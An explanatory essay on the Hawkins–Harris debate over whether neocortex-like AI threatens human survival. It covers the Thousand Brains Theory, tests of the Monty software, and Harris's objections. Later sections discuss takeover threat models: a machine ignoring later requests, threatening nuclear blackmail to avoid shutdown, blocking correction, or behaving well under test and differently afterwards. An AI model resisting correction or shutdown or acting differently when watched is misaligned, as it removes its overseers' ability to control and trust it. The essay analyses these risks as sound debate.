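# Jeff Hawkins and Sam Harris on Whether AI Threatens Human Survival

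## The 2021 conversation and the brain theory behind it

In July 2021 Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, argued that intelligent machines modelled on the human neocortex would pose no threat to human survival. He was speaking to the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, who did not accept the argument, in *The Future of Intelligence* (2021), episode 255 of Harris's podcast *Making Sense*. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and Hawkins treats it as the organ of intelligence. In his view, a machine that reproduced only the neocortex would understand the world without wanting anything from it.

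An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people want. Those who see AI as an existential risk mostly fear that somebody will build a very capable system before anyone has solved this problem. A month after the Harris episode, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), Hawkins called AI a dangerous technology, perhaps more so than most, and said he worried about how people would apply it. But he denied that an AI system would ever try to wipe us out on its own.

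### The speakers and the recording

Hawkins began his career in semiconductors. According to the website Dementia Researcher, his interest in the brain began with a 1979 *Scientific American* article by Francis Crick. He later co-founded Palm and Handspring, where he designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and the Treo smartphone. He founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and the research company Numenta in 2005, according to the notes to Hawkins, Pande and Winarsky's 2021 podcast *The Theory of a Thousand Brains*. The podcast was about his new book, *A Thousand Brains*, which has a chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence and, two chapters later, one on the existential risks of human intelligence.

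Harris is best known for his books, including *The End of Faith* and *Waking Up*, and for his podcast, *Making Sense*. He had discussed the subject before the 2021 conversation. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists a 2018 episode with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, and a 2020 episode on existential risk with the philosopher Toby Ord.

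The free version of the Hawkins episode runs about 58 minutes and stops as Hawkins starts to answer Harris's main objections. Only subscribers can hear the rest, so the public knows it only through what paying listeners have quoted. In a thread on Numenta's forum titled *The Future of Intelligence*, listeners complained that the recording breaks off just where it gets interesting, and Numenta replied that it had no copy to share.

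The fullest free account of Hawkins's side is his Lex Fridman Podcast interview of 8 August 2021. Hawkins told Fridman that the problem was Harris's talk of intuition. He thought Harris was guessing, while he was describing a mechanism he understood and was building. Harris was not there to respond. The available transcript is also machine-made (it renders "entorhinal cortex" as "enteronocortex"), so its exact wording is not fully reliable.

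### From a coffee cup to abstract thought

Hawkins thinks being intelligent means having a learned model of the world, and the brain's predictions are evidence of that model. His standard example is a finger touching a coffee cup. Before the fingertip lands, the brain expects to feel smooth ceramic on the side, an edge at the rim, or something different on the bottom. We tend to notice these expectations only when one is wrong.

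The brain makes predictions like this for touch, sight and speech. Here Hawkins builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in the 1970s that the whole neocortex runs one common algorithm. Under a microscope, its regions have the same kinds of cell in a similar arrangement, even though one region serves vision and another language. Mountcastle inferred that a region's job depends on what it connects to. In people born blind, for instance, the visual region takes on other work. Many neuroscientists accept the idea, but not all.

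The repeating unit in Mountcastle's proposal is the cortical column, a small vertical piece of neocortex. Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 columns, based on a neocortex of about 1,500 square centimetres and one square millimetre per column. He compares a column, which contains around 100,000 neurons, to a grain of rice.

To predict what the fingertip will feel, a column has to track where the fingertip is on the cup. The fingertip's position relative to the body is not enough, because the cup can move or turn. The column needs a reference frame, a system for recording where something is relative to something else, much as a computer model of a house gives coordinates to the front door and the roof. The same is true for every patch of skin and every patch of the retina. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group deduced that columns must have reference frames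 because the predictions require them. This is a persuasive argument about what the cortex needs, but weaker evidence of how the cortex does it.

Hawkins bases the mechanism on cells in evolutionarily older parts of the brain. The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex contain cells that track where an animal is in a room. One type, the grid cell, fires at many regularly spaced places, so it takes a combination of grid cells to identify a location. In a simplified example, three rings contain three, four and five cells, with one cell active in each ring, and every step forward moves the activity along by one cell in all three. The combination repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, so twelve cells can distinguish sixty positions. Real grid cells work in more than one dimension and in much larger numbers. Hawkins proposes that evolution copied this mechanism into the columns of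 the neocortex, where it maps objects such as cups.

A column with input from one fingertip can therefore learn the whole cup if the finger moves enough. This is the central claim of the Thousand Brains Theory. Thousands of columns each hold their own model of the cup, and there is no master copy. Someone reaching into a dark box with one finger has to feel around before recognising what is inside. With a whole hand, they often recognise it at the first grasp, because the columns combine their candidates and settle on the object that fits what all of them sense, a process Hawkins calls voting.

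Hawkins is less certain of the details than the theory's name suggests. When Fridman asked where he might be wrong, he said the thousand models of a cup could be partial sub-models and that he worried about whether each column really is an independent modelling system.

Hawkins then extends the scheme to everything people know. In his view, facts about history, democracy or mathematics also sit at locations in reference frames, and thinking is movement from one location to the next. He draws on Mountcastle to argue that if the same tissue handles cups and politics, it presumably handles them in the same way. Hawkins told Fridman that the neuroscience on this point is very clear. However, this step is both the most important in the theory and the least detailed. It is fairly obvious what a location on a cup is, but not at all obvious what a location in democracy is, or what would count as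 moving between two of them.

Hawkins concludes from this that an intelligent machine must learn by moving, store what it learns in reference frames, and have many models rather than one big one. The movement can be virtual, as when a program explores the internet by following links. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), a talk on the current state of the work, he also says that such a machine must learn continuously and need little training data.

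Hawkins leaves drives off the list. He divides the brain into a new part, the neocortex, which models the world, and an old part, which is everything else. He places emotions and the desire to survive, both products of evolution, in the old part. He says a copy of the neocortex alone would be like a map, which has no intentions. Other scientists have criticised this division, and Hawkins's own theory blurs it somewhat, since the mapping machinery in the columns began in the old brain.

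### Monty, the theory in software

Hawkins and his colleagues have built part of this. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) traces the project from 2021 to its launch as a non-profit. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), by Viviane Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins, describes the design of the project's first system, which they named Monty after Mountcastle.

Monty's counterpart to the cortical column is the learning module. It stores an object as a set of points, each with a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour. As the sensor moves across an object, the module updates its position on the stored model by a simple sum:

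new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

R is the object's orientation, and applying its inverse converts a movement through the room into a movement relative to the object. R is unknown during recognition, so the module tracks many hypotheses at once, each combining a possible object, its orientation and the sensor's location on it. Every observation raises or lowers each hypothesis's score, and the module stops when one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin. Several modules can also vote, and they have to agree on the object's position as well as its identity.

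A learning module can also direct the sensor. If its two leading guesses are a mug and a soup can, it computes the point where their shapes differ most, which would be on the handle, and sends the sensor there by issuing what the designers call a goal state. The designers wrote that rule, and a goal of this kind is very far from a wish to survive, but it is issued by the component that stands in for the cortex.

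*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative test of Monty. The researchers used 77 household objects in a simulator, presented one at a time. During learning, Monty scanned each object in 14 orientations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and the researchers supplied the correct name and orientation each time. They then tested recognition under increasingly difficult conditions. Random guessing would identify the right object 1.3% of the time.

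| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New random orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, noise, and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row means that Monty recognises most objects by shape alone. Leadholm and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of deep-learning image classifier, on the same objects. After a single view of each object, Monty named about 50% correctly and a transformer trained from scratch about 30%. A transformer that had already learned from 14 million images named the objects about as well as Monty did from a few views, but was worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one after another, Monty kept nearly all of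 its knowledge, while the transformer overwrote what it had learned earlier.

These results support what Hawkins says about learning quickly from little data. They are weaker evidence of how Monty would compare with the best current vision systems, because the transformer design dates from about 2021 and the experimenters did not use the usual techniques for getting more out of a small training set. Leadholm and colleagues do not claim that Monty is better in general.

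They also acknowledge what it lacks. The test used rigid, stationary objects and left out objects made of other objects (such as Hawkins's example of a cup with a logo on it), things that move by themselves, and actions that change the world. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *2025 Q3 Review* (2025), the team was still working out how to model object behaviour. By the project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), the team had improved its modelling of composite objects and had a prototype running in a physics simulator.

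A more basic gap is that Monty, according to *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), does not record the order in which it meets features. A sweep from a smooth patch over a curve to an edge therefore yields the same evidence as the reverse sweep. In his first book, *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins had named storing sequences as a defining feature of the brain's memory.

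In 2019, in his first interview with Lex Fridman (*Jeff Hawkins*, episode 25 of the Lex Fridman Podcast), Hawkins expected machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years, or by about 2039, if AI researchers adopted his account of the cortex. In 2021 he told Fridman that the core component, an engineered equivalent of a cortical column, would not take decades and might, on an optimistic view, take a few years. Five years later, the Thousand Brains Project has a column-like module that recognises household objects. At the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), in December 2025, an audience member asked the team how it would extend Monty to abstract thought and planning.

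This gap matters to the argument with Harris. Hawkins is confident about how such machines will behave because he believes he knows their mechanism in detail, and he can now demonstrate that mechanism on a mug. But no machine of his design can yet plan or think abstractly, the abilities that worry people like Harris, so his predictions about machines that can do so can't yet be checked against a working example.

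## Hawkins's case that intelligent machines will not turn on us

With no such machine to observe, Hawkins argues from what he thinks intelligence is. He set out the case in *A Thousand Brains* and repeated it in interviews during 2021. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model, like a map, wants nothing.
3. Human drives, including the desire to survive, come from the old brain.
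4. Engineers can build the equivalent of a neocortex without copying the old brain.
5. So an intelligent machine will have only the motives its designers give it.

Hawkins begins by defining intelligence by how a system works rather than by how much it can do. On Guy Kawasaki's podcast *Remarkable People* in 2021, he compared this to the way we define computers. The chip in his coffee maker and a machine in a data centre are both computers because they work on the same principles, even though the chip does far less. Likewise, he counts a mouse as intelligent, and he would count a machine that worked on the right principles even if it did nothing a human can do. Many AI researchers instead define intelligence as skill at achieving goals. By that definition, a system without goals would not be intelligent.

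The map in step 2 is Hawkins's favourite analogy. A general can use a map to wage war and a merchant can use the same map to trade, but the map has no goals of its own. However, the model he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast does more than a paper map, because people also plan with it. If he wants to spread a new idea, he can imagine writing a book, recording a podcast or telling a neighbour, and predict how each would turn out before doing any of them. This is closer to a route planner, which has no goal until somebody enters a destination but then works out the route itself.

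Fridman pressed Hawkins on step 3, suggesting that because awareness of death gives people urgency, a machine might come to value its own survival because that helps it get things done. Hawkins answered that we don't learn to want to live. Evolution built the desire into us, and into the hummingbird in his backyard, which cares for its offspring without being especially clever. The hummingbird is good evidence that an animal can have drives without much intelligence, but Hawkins needs to show that great intelligence can exist without drives. No animal is an example of that, because every animal with a neocortex also has an old brain, so he relies on his account of how the brain divides the work.

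Hawkins also thinks a machine could understand human drives without sharing them. Fridman, who has studied self-driving cars, pointed out that a car in Manhattan has to understand how drivers and pedestrians test each other's nerve. Hawkins agreed that a machine could learn this, just as he could study the culture of apes without being an ape. He thinks an intelligent machine could even be conscious, but that consciousness wouldn't give it desires.

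On step 4, Hawkins told Kawasaki that giving machines their own drives would mean recreating the other parts of the brain, which is very hard and which nobody was doing. He told Fridman that a machine built on his principles can't give itself goals, just as a program can't add a register to the chip it runs on. A register is a small storage slot inside a processor.

That comparison works only if goals are like circuits. If they are more like software, it works against Hawkins, because software often does things that the chip's designers never planned. Hawkins himself said in the same interview that the builder of a computer can't predict what people will use it for, and gave computer viruses as an example.

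### From a map to a working machine

Hawkins told Fridman that a map on its own is inert, so engineers have to put it inside something. A complete intelligent machine needs a physical or virtual body, some goals, and some idea of what is dangerous and what it shouldn't do. The whole argument depends on this point, because steps 1 to 4 describe only one part of the machine, and any machine people would use will also have goals.

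Hawkins accepts that intelligent machines can have goals, but he claims that goals don't appear by themselves when a machine becomes intelligent. He said that a very smart car would need its makers to tell it what matters in driving, and that it would not wake up one day tired of driving and full of better ideas.

This leaves a gap between step 5 and the conclusion that machines won't threaten our survival. A machine with only the motives its designers gave it is safe if they chose good motives and the machine ended up with the ones they intended, but nothing about the neocortex implies either condition.

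Hawkins's view of our own species shows why the gap matters. He told Kawasaki that the true threat to humanity's long-term survival is human intelligence, which has produced nuclear weapons and, less directly, climate change. He sees a person as a neocortex joined to a set of goals, and that combination worries him. He could reply that our goals came from evolution and that engineers will choose better ones for machines. But that is a prediction about engineers, and he has much less authority on that subject than on the cortex.

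### Two improbabilities and a braking car

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins addresses the most familiar version of the worry, goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a goal that harms people and they can't stop it. He compares it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water after he wants it to stop. He writes that the threat depends on two improbable things. The machine would have to accept our first request but ignore later ones, and it would have to command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. Because the threat requires both, he needs to rule out only one.

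Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine to ignore later requests. Designers have to add motivations deliberately, and he thinks nobody would add that one. This assumes that a machine will obey unless someone designs it not to. If a machine's existing goal could give it a reason to resist new instructions, it could disobey without a designer adding that motivation, and Hawkins's question would miss the point.

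Hawkins writes that the resources the machine would need include control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He considers whether it could use blackmail as a shortcut, by threatening to use nuclear weapons under its control if anyone tried to switch it off. He answers that people already guard against such threats from one another. No one person or organisation controls the whole internet, and launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person.

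These are sensible precautions, but they protect us only as long as people keep to them when machines are involved. Hawkins also weakened the point about resources when he told Fridman that a lot of people could now create an engineered virus capable of wiping out humanity. If so, a machine with a harmful goal could wipe us out with the same resources those people would need, without taking over the world's factories and transport.

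Hawkins writes that intelligent machines will have built-in safety behaviours, as his own car does. The car obeys him until it detects that he is about to hit something, then overrides him and brakes. In the book he relates this to the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people and must obey them unless obeying would cause harm.

When Fridman suggested that engineers would find it useful for an AI system to refuse some commands, Hawkins agreed and said that such systems would of course sometimes ignore us. He denied only that they would do so for purposes of their own. The car illustrates that distinction, but it is an easy case for a safeguard because engineers can define an imminent collision by distance and speed, which sensors can measure. Nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a business plan or a piece of medical research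 will harm people.

### Misuse and self-replication

Hawkins concedes that AI poses dangers. His worries include bad actors and people who don't understand the consequences of what they are doing. He gave Kawasaki the example of a computer in a guided missile, which is dangerous, though we still build computers. He expects the same trade-off with intelligent machines, which he thinks will help us understand and reduce other risks, such as climate change.

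Hawkins worries most about self-replication. He told Fridman that intelligence is "not risky at all" but that self-replication scares him, and that a virus can be deadly without intelligence. He advised against ever creating a self-replicating system.

This fits his theory. Hawkins holds that drives come from evolution, and he told Fridman that evolution requires replication. Machines that copied themselves with small variations would therefore be subject to selection, and those that happened to act in ways that kept them going would leave more copies. In time, the machines could come to behave as if they wanted to survive, although no designer had given them that goal. Step 5 would then be false for these machines by Hawkins's own reasoning.

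Hawkins thought self-replicating machines were far off. A factory that builds factories would have to find its own raw materials and energy and run its whole supply chain, and he said nobody would manage that in the next hundred years. When Fridman brought up Tesla's ambition to turn raw materials into finished cars in a single factory, Hawkins replied that it isn't self-replication if people are still involved. But his hundred-year estimate applies to factories, and he had said that the danger also exists in the virtual world, where programs are easy to copy.

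Fridman also objected that as systems become more intelligent, profit will increasingly tempt companies to sell products that reproduce themselves. Hawkins was willing to suppose that this was true. He saw it as a reason to understand the risks and regulate them, as society does with other things that make money for some people and harm others, but not as a reason to stop building intelligent machines.

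That may well be the right policy, but it relies on governments to restrain companies that want to build something dangerous. Hawkins began with a different argument, claiming that he knows how the machine will behave because he knows its mechanism. Knowing how cortical columns work doesn't help anyone predict whether governments will succeed.

Hawkins made a similar argument to Harris. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's write-up of the episode, he said that an intelligent machine would be much more like a smart computer than a person, "unless we put some bad things in it". He added that people could make bad computers or bad cars, but "we don't do that." The listener was not reassured, and wrote that every culture believes this about itself until its norms break down. Hawkins also told Harris that he worried about the matter a lot and didn't want to do something stupid.

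### The same view before and after 2021

Hawkins had held this position for years before he met Harris. In *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*, the investor Steve Jurvetson quotes an *EE Times* report of a 2014 conference where he and Hawkins spoke. Hawkins told the audience that AI isn't inherently dangerous but the ability to self-replicate is. He also predicted that reverse engineering the cortex would be finished in less than five years. It wasn't, which is a reason for some caution about how completely he understands the machines he describes.

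A few months later, Sherman (2015) quoted Hawkins and four other experts in a *Fortune* article, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*. Hawkins said technology based on the neocortex would not lead to self-replicating robots with uncontrollable intentions, and "There is no existential threat." He limited this claim to the coming decades and added that people could easily change direction if new threats appeared. The claim is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that we would notice a threat while we could still act.

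In Recode Decode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), Hawkins and his co-founder Dubinsky told the journalist Kara Swisher why people shouldn't fear a takeover by machines. Christy picked out another moment from the interview in *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, on Numenta's forum. Swisher had asked whether the human brain was getting better, and Hawkins asked in return how humanity could embrace more of the neocortex and shed more of the old brain's emotions. He sees the old brain as a source of trouble in people, so it makes sense that he finds a machine without one reassuring.

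Hawkins gave the same answer in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the question more urgent. In *AI will not destroy humanity*, an interview with Sima for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, he named misinformation and warfare as obvious problems but said, "I don't see any direct existential risk through AI." He referred readers to his book for his reasons. But the book's argument, like his 2015 statement, is about machines modelled on the neocortex, and in 2023 he was speaking about AI in general.

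Hawkins's 2024 interview with Daniel Faggella on *The Trajectory* is part of a series about which intelligences deserve to steer the future after humanity. The interview's title describes an AGI that would preserve knowledge and outlive us. Hawkins had explained the idea to Fridman three years earlier. He doesn't want humans to die out, but if they do, he would like intelligent machines to have left Earth with what we know, much as children carry on from their parents.

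Hawkins's hope for machines that cross the galaxy after their makers are gone is in tension with his comparison of intelligence to an inert map. Such a machine would need to keep itself running with nobody there to correct it, so its designers would have to deliberately give it something like the will to survive. Hawkins's argument allows for that, because he only says that such a drive won't appear unless someone puts it there. But his reassurance would not apply to one of the machines he most wants to see.

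### Why he says language models are not intelligent

Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains* has a chapter called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI". In 2021 he told Kawasaki that no existing machine was even close to working on the principles that intelligence requires. He considered the programs that beat human champions at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* clever solutions to single problems.

He extended this to language models in the Jiemian interview. He said chatbots know only "the statistics of text" and can only play back text based on what humans have written, whereas people learn by moving around, touching things and seeing what happens. He attributed the recent progress to very large amounts of training data, with no fundamentally new algorithms, and predicted that ChatGPT would stay limited for as long as it couldn't move and interact with the world. He wasn't hostile to the technology,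 and Numenta was selling a way to run language models more cheaply.

Hawkins has not softened his position since. In *AI Isn't Intelligent*, a later interview with Baratunde Thurston for Life with Machines, he called deep learning fancy pattern matching and said true intelligence would come only from understanding how the brain produces it. He also expects machines built that way to surpass us eventually.

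The claim about ChatGPT dates from 2023, when most people knew language models as programs that answered questions in a chat window. Many models now browse the web, run code and respond to the results. Hawkins accepts virtual movement, so his objection about movement applies less clearly to them than to the original ChatGPT. They still fall short of his other requirements, such as continuous learning.

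Language models may still be unsafe even if Hawkins is right that they are not intelligent in his sense. His argument that a machine will lack human drives depends on the brain keeping its model of the world separate from its desires. A language model has no such division, and it learns from text written by people who have both a model of the world and desires.

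## Harris's objections and Hawkins's replies

Harris doubted that anyone could copy the reasoning part of a brain without also copying its desires. He also argued that even if Hawkins was right that this could be done, a mind far faster than ours could go wrong in ways its makers would have no chance to fix. The first objection is closer to Harris's training as a neuroscientist, but it weakens Hawkins's case less than the second.

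### Whether reason needs emotion

Harris cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a successful businessman until a brain tumour and the operation to remove it destroyed tissue there. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, and he could list his options and predict where each would lead. But he felt very little, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage through bad choices. Damasio concluded that feelings mark options as good or bad, and that people decide badly without those marks.

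Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested similar patients with a card game in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Players draw from four decks. Two pay $100 a card, but occasional large losses leave the player $250 behind after ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 ahead after ten. Before they could explain why, healthy players began to avoid the bad decks and to sweat slightly when about to draw from one. The patients didn't sweat in advance, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which they were. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they favoured them. The sweating may therefore not have guided them, though the patients' poor choices still need explaining.

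Hawkins brought up the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett argues that the brain has no ready-made circuit for fear or anger, and that it builds each emotion from signals about the state of the body and concepts the person has learned. This partly supports Hawkins, because a machine with no heartbeat or blood sugar to regulate would lack those bodily signals. But in Hawkins's own theory the learned concepts are in the neocortex, so the neocortex would help produce emotion. Damasio's patients also suggest that it does, since the region they had lost is part of the neocortex.

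Hawkins replied to Harris that people need emotion to reason but a cortical model would not. He is probably right about the machine. A chess program ranks thousands of positions and picks the best without feeling anything, but it needs a score that makes one position better than another. The case of Damasio's patient Elliot suggests that people also need a way to rank outcomes, since he could predict them but had lost much of his ability to rank them. Damasio's work therefore suggests that a machine able only to predict would be bad at deciding what to do, though it doesn't show that an intelligent machine must have emotions.

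### Where the brain keeps its motives

Hawkins explains the division of the brain partly through its evolution, with a new part responsible for knowledge added to an old part responsible for desires. Biologists reject this history. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, criticise the belief that evolution added newer structures, and with them more complex mental abilities, on top of older ones. They write that neurobiologists gave it up long ago, although psychology textbooks still teach it. The best-known version came from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who thought each person had three semi-independent brains, the lowest of them reptilian. But as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out, the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian layer.

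Hawkins can give up the history and keep his argument, which requires only that one part of the brain learn a model and another supply the drives. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has redrawn the division on that basis, as Adam Marblestone describes in an essay for Asterisk magazine. Byrnes's learning subsystem starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. It includes the neocortex, along with the hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which Hawkins would put in the old brain. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It follows rules mostly fixed by evolution and sends out the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

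The learning and steering subsystems have to work closely together. Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, which would come largely from the steering subsystem, even though that subsystem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict how the steering subsystem is about to react. Over time, they link inborn reactions to concepts that evolution could not have specified in advance, such as a colleague's good opinion.

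Evidence from young songbirds gives this some support. A bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memorised one, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and it stops correcting itself. Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated.

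Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the same division to explain a surprise in recent atlases of the mouse brain. Researchers had sorted millions of cells by which genes were active in them and found thousands of distinct types. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex, as the seat of higher thought, to have the most variety. In fact the greatest variety was deep in the brain, in places like the hypothalamus and the brainstem, while the cortex repeated largely the same types from one area to the next. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

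number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵃ

In the learning regions, *a* is below 1, so a region with ten times the neurons has far fewer than ten times the types. In the steering regions, *a* is above 1. In their explanation, a general-purpose learner can grow by copying one design, but every inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuits.

The cell-type counts in the atlases support Hawkins's claim, borrowed from Mountcastle, that the cortex repeats a single design, but they are weaker evidence about motives. The atlases cover mice, and a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells do. Many of the types may be involved in functions such as swallowing, which uses dozens of muscles and has to be timed around breathing. Chen and Macosko also credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so their paper doesn't independently confirm his. More direct evidence comes from experiments they cite, in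 which stimulating particular groups of cells made rodents thirsty or itchy, and from people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

This research supports Hawkins's main point, that drives originate largely outside the neocortex, but not his picture of a calm neocortex troubled by a primitive old brain. Chen and Macosko place compassion and curiosity among the inborn drives, alongside hunger. Curiosity matters most here because Hawkins holds that an intelligent machine must learn by moving, and something has to determine where it moves next. Monty's designers wrote a rule for this. A machine that explored the world for itself would need at least a simple drive to explore, so even the learning Hawkins describes involves some motivation.

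### Believing by default

Harris also raised the idea, held by Spinoza, that people at first accept a statement simply by understanding it. Descartes thought that people understand a claim first and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, even understanding a statement involves taking a stance, and the model of the world that Hawkins describes as neutral looks less so.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested this in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993). Students read reports of two robberies as the text moved across a screen, after being told that statements in black were true and those in red were false. The false statements made a robber's crime look worse for some readers and milder for others. Half the students also had to watch for a digit while they read. Students who could concentrate mostly discounted the false statements. They recommended about 7 years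 in prison when these made the crime look worse and 6 when they made it look milder. The distracted students recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6 when they made it look milder.

This fits the idea that disbelief takes an extra step, which distraction can prevent. But Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found that distraction did not push people towards belief if knowing a statement was false gave them useful information.

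Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale from false to true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from about 4.2 to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed roughly level. Ratings of the repeated statements rose whether the statements were true or false.

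Both experiments show a bias in what people believe, but Harris needs evidence of a motive. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high is biased but has no motive. Likewise, a mind that accepts claims too easily would make mistakes without having any aim of its own.

Harris's own research is more relevant. Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2008) scanned 14 adults while they judged statements to be true, false or undecidable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that Damasio's patients had lost, was more active when participants accepted a statement than when they rejected it. Perhaps people judge truth with some of the brain processes they use to judge what is good for them. However, a single brain region can do several jobs, and a finding about human brains doesn't show that a machine would have to judge truth in the same way.

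### One chance to get it right

Harris also argued that the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would have to get it right on the first try. Engineers normally learn from failure. Car makers, for example, added better brakes and seat belts after people had died in crashes. But people might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence could stop them from correcting it.

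*Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, reports that Harris also argued that such a machine would be too complex and too fast for its makers to follow, so there must be countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins answered that there was risk, but not existential risk, because the machine would have only the brain people gave it. His 2015 assurance that people could easily change direction would hold only if weaker machines failed first, in similar ways, and left people enough time to learn from the failures.

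Harris added that far more of the minds someone could build would be misaligned with human interests than aligned with them. That is plausible, since most conceivable sets of goals have nothing to do with human welfare. But we can infer little about risk from this until we know how designers choose among the possibilities. Suppose a thousand designs would do a job equally well and only one is safe. Designers who chose at random would get the safe one 0.1% of the time. If they had a test that the safe design always passed and 99% of the unsafe ones failed, about ten unsafe designs would also pass, and a random choice among the designs that passed would have about a 9% chance of being safe. With a test that caught 99.99% of the unsafe ones, the chance would be about 91%.

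Belrose and Pope make a similar objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), which is about AI systems that might secretly plot against their makers. They point out that most of the neural networks that could fit a set of training examples perfectly would do badly on new ones, yet the networks engineers train often do well because training doesn't pick at random.

So Harris's count doesn't show that a misaligned machine is likely. But it does make safety depend on testing, and Hawkins's reply on that point is too quick. People design and train a learning machine, and the training determines much of its behavior. A test of the trained machine is reliable only to the extent that it resembles later use. If a system behaves well under test and differently afterwards, a stricter version of the same test won't help.

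### Nineteen thousand years in a week

Harris often makes the argument from speed, and he gave the sum in a 2016 TED talk. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the chemistry of the brain, so a machine no cleverer than its makers might still think a million times faster. In one week it would do a million weeks of thinking:

1,000,000 weeks ÷ 52.2 weeks per year ≈ 19,000 years

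The arithmetic is right, but the figure of a million compares the speed of a computer's parts with that of a brain's parts. A computer may need many more steps to produce a thought than a brain, which has billions of cells working at once. The figure is best read as an illustration of how large the gap could become.

The underlying fear is an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines and their intelligence rises rapidly. In chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins replies that people can do so many different things that no machine will surpass them at all of them. He also argues that knowledge of the world keeps changing and growing, so no machine could ever master it. The first reply overstates what a machine would need. To start an intelligence explosion, it would have to be very good at AI research, but not at unrelated tasks such as pruning roses. The second reply is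 stronger. If intelligence is a learned model of the world, a machine has to keep observing the world to improve that model, and a faster processor wouldn't speed up the things it observes, such as a seedling's growth.

This limit should matter least in AI research, since most of its experiments run on computers. In November 2026 the AI evaluation non-profit METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up that research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A small team had spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

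The estimate is rough. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Still, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

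A doubling is a long way from a million. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to produce it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Her simple model treats thinking and experiments as equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' labour) × √(computing power for experiments)

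If computing power stays the same, researchers have to do four times the work to double the rate of discovery. Cotra estimates that discoveries must be arriving two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She then raises the labour figure to about ten times, because each new discovery is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

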